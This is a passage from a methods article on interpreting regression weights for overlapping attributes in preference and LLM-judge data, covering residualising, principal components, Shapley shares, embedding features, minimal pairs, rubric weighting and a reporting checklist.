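Wurm and Fisicaro demonstrate this with the reading times of ten people on seven sentences. The predictors are the number of words and the number of new arguments (roughly, the new things a sentence mentions), which correlate at 0.70. Each predicts reading time on its own, but only the word count is significant when both are in the model. Residualising the word count does not change its coefficient or standard error. The coefficient on new arguments returns to 1.512, its value in a model without the word count, and its standard error falls from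 0.477 in that model to 0.305. New arguments, which were not significant alongside the original word count, now have a coefficient about five standard errors from zero, although the model fits no better.

Researchers can also wrongly blame residualising for a sign flip. In one language study, a predictor had weights of −0.27, −0.28 and 0.00 in three age groups when used alone. When it was residualised and entered with a second predictor, its weights were 0.28, 0.17 and 0.60. The researchers suspected a quirk of the residualising, but Wurm and Fisicaro point out that adding the second predictor would have produced the same positive weights without it.

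In a logistic regression, the shared credit is reassigned in the same way, but the unchanged attribute's weight only roughly matches the weight it would have alone. With a ridge or lasso penalty, the predictions can change too, because the penalty applies to different variables.

Printing the first two rows of the table side by side is more informative. A large difference between an attribute's two weights, such as 0.65 and −0.11 for detail, is a sign that the conclusion depends on the overlap. The drawback is a longer table that doesn't end in a single ranking.

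### Principal components and factor scores

With two standardised attributes, the principal components are their sum and difference. A regression on both components makes the same predictions as a regression on the attributes, and converting its weights back into weights on detail and helpfulness gives the same standard errors as the original regression.

The weights become steadier only if the analyst discards a component. Discarding the difference gives detail and helpfulness a weight of 0.39 each, as merging did. Analysts usually discard the components with the least variance, without looking at the preferences. Here, the difference accounts for only 7.5% of the variance in the scores but 12% of the preference variance that the model explains. With fourteen attributes, each component can mix all fourteen with positive and negative signs, which makes even a precise weight hard to put into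 words.

Using factor scores requires the stronger assumption that an unobserved quality causes several of the attribute scores. If that is true, the factor's weight measures how strongly that quality predicts preference. But if the scores overlap because of a halo effect, where the judge's overall impression of a response shifts its score on each attribute, a factor labelled "general quality" may be measuring that effect instead.

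### Shapley shares

Another approach divides the explained variance among the attributes instead of dividing the weights. An attribute's credit depends on when it enters the model, so analysts average that credit over every possible order. Grömping compares the main methods of this kind in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) treats the best-known version, general dominance, as the Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

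With two attributes there are only two orders.

| Order of entry | Credit to detail | Credit to helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Detail first | 42.2% | 22.1% |
| Helpfulness first | 0.3% | 64.0% |
| Average (Shapley) | 21.3% | 43.0% |

The averages add up to the 64.3% that the model explains, so detail gets a third of the total.

These shares are much more stable than the weights. Each share is computed from the explained variances of whole models, which a sample can estimate precisely even when it can't estimate the weights precisely. In the next table, only detail's correlation with the outcome changes.

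| Detail's correlation with the outcome | Joint weight on detail | Detail's share of the explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.11 | 33% |
| 0.68 | 0 | 36% |
| 0.71 | 0.11 | 39% |

The weight goes from negative to positive while the share barely moves. The drawback of that stability is that the share gives almost no indication of whether people like detail, dislike it or ignore it once helpfulness is fixed. In the middle row, people respond only to helpfulness, but detail still gets 36% of the credit because it predicts helpfulness, and no amount of data would bring that down to zero.

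Shares also depend on the attribute list. If the middle example included detail twice under different names, the two copies would together receive 48%, again with no change in anyone's choices. Computing exact shares requires 16,384 models for fourteen attributes and would require about 10²⁶ for the 87 in *JudgeProfile*, so an analyst would have to approximate those shares. For logistic regression, the analyst must also choose a substitute for explained variance, and different substitutes can give different shares.

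A Shapley share is suitable for describing how much a set of scores contributes to prediction when there is no reason to put one attribute first. Averaging over the orders in which attributes enter the model is a convention for dividing shared credit, and it isn't derived from annotators' choices.

### Choosing distinct attributes

Researchers can avoid some overlap before scoring begins. Ivey and colleagues studied 16,940 answers from 343 interviews in 14 research projects to find which characteristics predict whether an answer contributed to the project's published findings. They collected proposed measures of quality from earlier work and merged those with nearly identical definitions, such as specificity and palpability. They left out "richness" because they considered it a combination of specificity and other characteristics already on the list, a kind of overlap that pairwise correlations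 can miss.

Ten characteristics remained. A program calculated three of them, and GPT-5.4 scored the other seven from 1 to 3, each with its own prompt. The variance inflation factors ranged from 1.06 to 2.25, so overlap among the characteristics multiplied each coefficient's standard error by at most 1.5. Relevance to a research question had the largest standardised weight, 0.536, followed by explaining why something matters to the speaker, at 0.137. Clarity had a weight of 0.001.

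The researchers then rescored the whole dataset three times, once with Gemini 3.1 Pro and twice with GPT-5.4 using reworded prompts. Relevance to a research question ranked first every time. Clarity was not significant in three of the four sets of scores, and some of the other small weights changed.

Ivey and colleagues also corrected for scoring error with simulation extrapolation (SIMEX), which adds noise to the scores, records how the fitted weights change, and extends the trend back to zero error. They based the amount of noise on the agreement between GPT-5.4 and human raters on 100 excerpts. As an example of the method, suppose an attribute has a true weight of 1, its true values have variance 1, and its scores contain error with variance 0.25. In a model with no other attributes, the fitted weight is 0.80. Raising the error variance to 0.50 and then 0.75 lowers the weight to 0.67 and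 then 0.57. Extending a curve through these three points back to zero error variance brings the estimate closer to 1.

Relevance to a research question still had by far the largest weight after the correction, but only four characteristics remained significant, down from seven. The weight on spontaneity, which was small but clearly positive in the original model, fell to 0.002 (p = 0.96). Spontaneity's VIF was only 1.86, so a low VIF did not prevent scoring error from distorting its weight.

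The correction probably doesn't remove all of the error, because it adds independent noise to each score, whereas judges often make related mistakes. When the researchers examined 40 of the worst disagreements between GPT-5.4 and people, ten involved short replies such as "mm-hmm", which the model rated lower than people did on most characteristics. GPT-5.4 also scored the outcome by comparing each answer with the published results, so a shared error could strengthen the link between relevance and the outcome. The study is a good example of how to choose and check attributes, but its weights describe a language model's estimate of usefulness rather than anyone's preferences.

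Careful selection of attributes can lower the VIFs, but if people distinguish correctness from helpfulness, a model that omits one can't estimate the separate effect of each on their preferences.

### Features found by software

Researchers can also use software to look for distinct attributes. Wedgwood and colleagues converted each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its text, and looked for patterns in the differences between paired responses. One of their methods was a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes each difference with about four features from a list of 32.

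A feature counted as interpretable if a written description of it correctly predicted which response in new pairs had more of it. The other columns show how well all 32 features predicted each language model's choices, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Interpretable features | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
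| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder, 32 features chosen by lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Components of a network trained on the choices | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Autoencoder on the same network | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Principal components are uncorrelated in the data used to find them, but people could interpret only four. The sparse autoencoder produced more than four times as many usable descriptions and predicted almost as well. The networks trained on the choices predicted much better, but most of their features were impossible to describe.

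None of this shows that the autoencoder's features are distinct. Wedgwood and colleagues report no correlations or VIFs for them, and the same features can still appear together even if few are active per pair. Two of the descriptions sound closely related: "directly fulfills the user's potentially sensitive request instead of refusing to answer" and "fulfills inappropriate or harmful content requests instead of refusing on safety or ethical grounds". The main text describes each effect as holding the other features constant, but the formula in the appendix includes only one feature and the difference in length, so each estimate can include the effects of related features.

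Movva and colleagues, who developed the method for human preference data, chose 32 features partly because longer lists were more redundant. They also compared the features with annotators' written explanations. In 5,000 pairs, 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive ones. Such explanations are useful evidence from outside the regression, though people often describe their own reasons badly.

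### Changing one attribute at a time

Minimal pairs, which differ in one attribute and match on the rest, supply the comparison that collinear data lack. When detail and helpfulness correlate at 0.95, the VIF is about 10. A pair that differs by one standard deviation on detail and not at all on helpfulness then gives about as much information about detail's weight as ten ordinary pairs, so 500 such pairs estimate that weight about as precisely as 5,000 ordinary ones.

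In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used minimal pairs to check a regression. They asked five language models which of two numbers or two first names they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item, across 50 versions of the question and both orders of the pair. They fitted a logistic regression to the choices, with features such as a number's size and divisibility or a name's popularity. Then they built new pairs that differed on one feature and matched as closely as possible on the others.

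| Feature | Wins in ordinary pairs | Wins in minimal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number is a multiple of 10 | 37–52% | 81–85% |
| Name was more popular among babies born in 2020 | 65–75% | 75–86% |

In ordinary pairs, the models seem indifferent to multiples of 10 or mildly averse to them. With the other features nearly fixed, they strongly prefer them. The likely explanation is that round numbers are never prime and tend to have low digit sums, and the models usually favoured primes and high digit sums. (Only about 44 ordinary pairs set a multiple of 10 against another number, so those win rates are also imprecise.)

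The joint regression's predictions for the minimal pairs correlated with the actual win rates at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of about 5 and 8 percentage points. A regression on ordinary pairs can therefore recover the separate effects of overlapping features. But the conditions were favourable, because most of the features came from exact calculations or official records rather than a judge's error-prone scores.

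Even with numbers, it is sometimes impossible to isolate one property perfectly. A number is divisible by 10 exactly when it is divisible by both 2 and 5, so two numbers that match on divisibility by 2 and by 5 cannot differ on divisibility by 10.

Full responses are much harder to edit. Adding detail makes a response longer and may add a useful fact or a false one. Correcting a wrong answer nearly always makes it more helpful, so there may be no realistic pair that differs in correctness but not in helpfulness. In that case, it makes little sense to ask about the effect of correctness with helpfulness held fixed, and more data won't change that. Blumer and colleagues chose short items because the words in a longer text interact in ways that make it hard to see what drove a choice.

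For attributes that an editor can separate, a test might go like this:

1. Take real responses and write two versions of each, one with the change and one without it. Rewriting both prevents the editor's style from marking only one of them.
2. Ask people whether the intended attribute changed and whether anything else did, and discard the failures. A language-model judge is less suitable for this step. GPT-3.5 lowered its grammar scores when only the facts had changed, so it would have rejected sound pairs.
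3. Show the two versions to new annotators in random order, without saying what differs, and record which one they prefer.

The main drawback is the need for new labels. Distinguishing a 55% win rate from an even split by two standard errors takes about 400 independent choices per attribute, or 5,600 for fourteen. The result is also specific to the kind of response the researchers edited and the question they asked. For example, when Blumer and colleagues asked a model which name it would "put first", it overwhelmingly chose the name that came first alphabetically.

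### Weighting criteria without preference labels

Sometimes a developer only wants a better total score. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, have a language model write yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, then reduce the weight of criteria that overlap. The weights are

w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) 1

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria and 1 is a column of ones. If two standardised criteria correlate at 0.9 and a third is unrelated to both, the weights are in the ratio 0.73 to 0.73 to 1. The overlapping pair then counts for 1.45 times as much as the third criterion, instead of twice as much.

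With GPT-4o as the judge, using these weights instead of equal weights on the same criteria raised accuracy from 70.0% to 73.3% on JudgeBench and from 71.2% to 73.7% on PPE, a set of human choices from Chatbot Arena. The JudgeBench gain is about 12 of 350 pairs and could be chance, but the PPE gain is more convincing because it comes from around 10,000 pairs.

The weights don't measure what people value, because the formula doesn't use preference labels. In justifying the weights, Shen and colleagues assume that, once the overlap between criteria is removed, there is no reason to expect one criterion to matter more than another.

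### What a paper should report

Ivey and colleagues publish definitions, VIFs, intervals, human agreement and results from a second judge, which is more than most papers on preference models offer. Before a paper interprets its weights, it should report:

- **The scoring.** Each attribute's definition, the judge, the prompts, and whether the judge scored the attributes together or separately.
- **The overlap.** Correlations and VIFs for the score differences that enter the model, calculated without the penalty.
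- **The fit.** The number of pairs and of distinct prompts, and the type and strength of any penalty.
- **Two weights per attribute.** The joint weight and the single-attribute weight on the same scale, both with intervals.
- **Group totals.** The summed weight of each set of near-synonyms, with an interval that includes the covariances and a note of when the researchers chose the groups.
- **Stability.** Results from bootstrap or split-half refits, and from a second judge's scores.
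- **Scoring error.** Agreement between the judge and people on each attribute, and how far the weights move after a correction such as SIMEX.
- **Edited pairs.** For any claim that people value an attribute for its own sake, the results of a test that changed that attribute, along with whatever else the edit changed.
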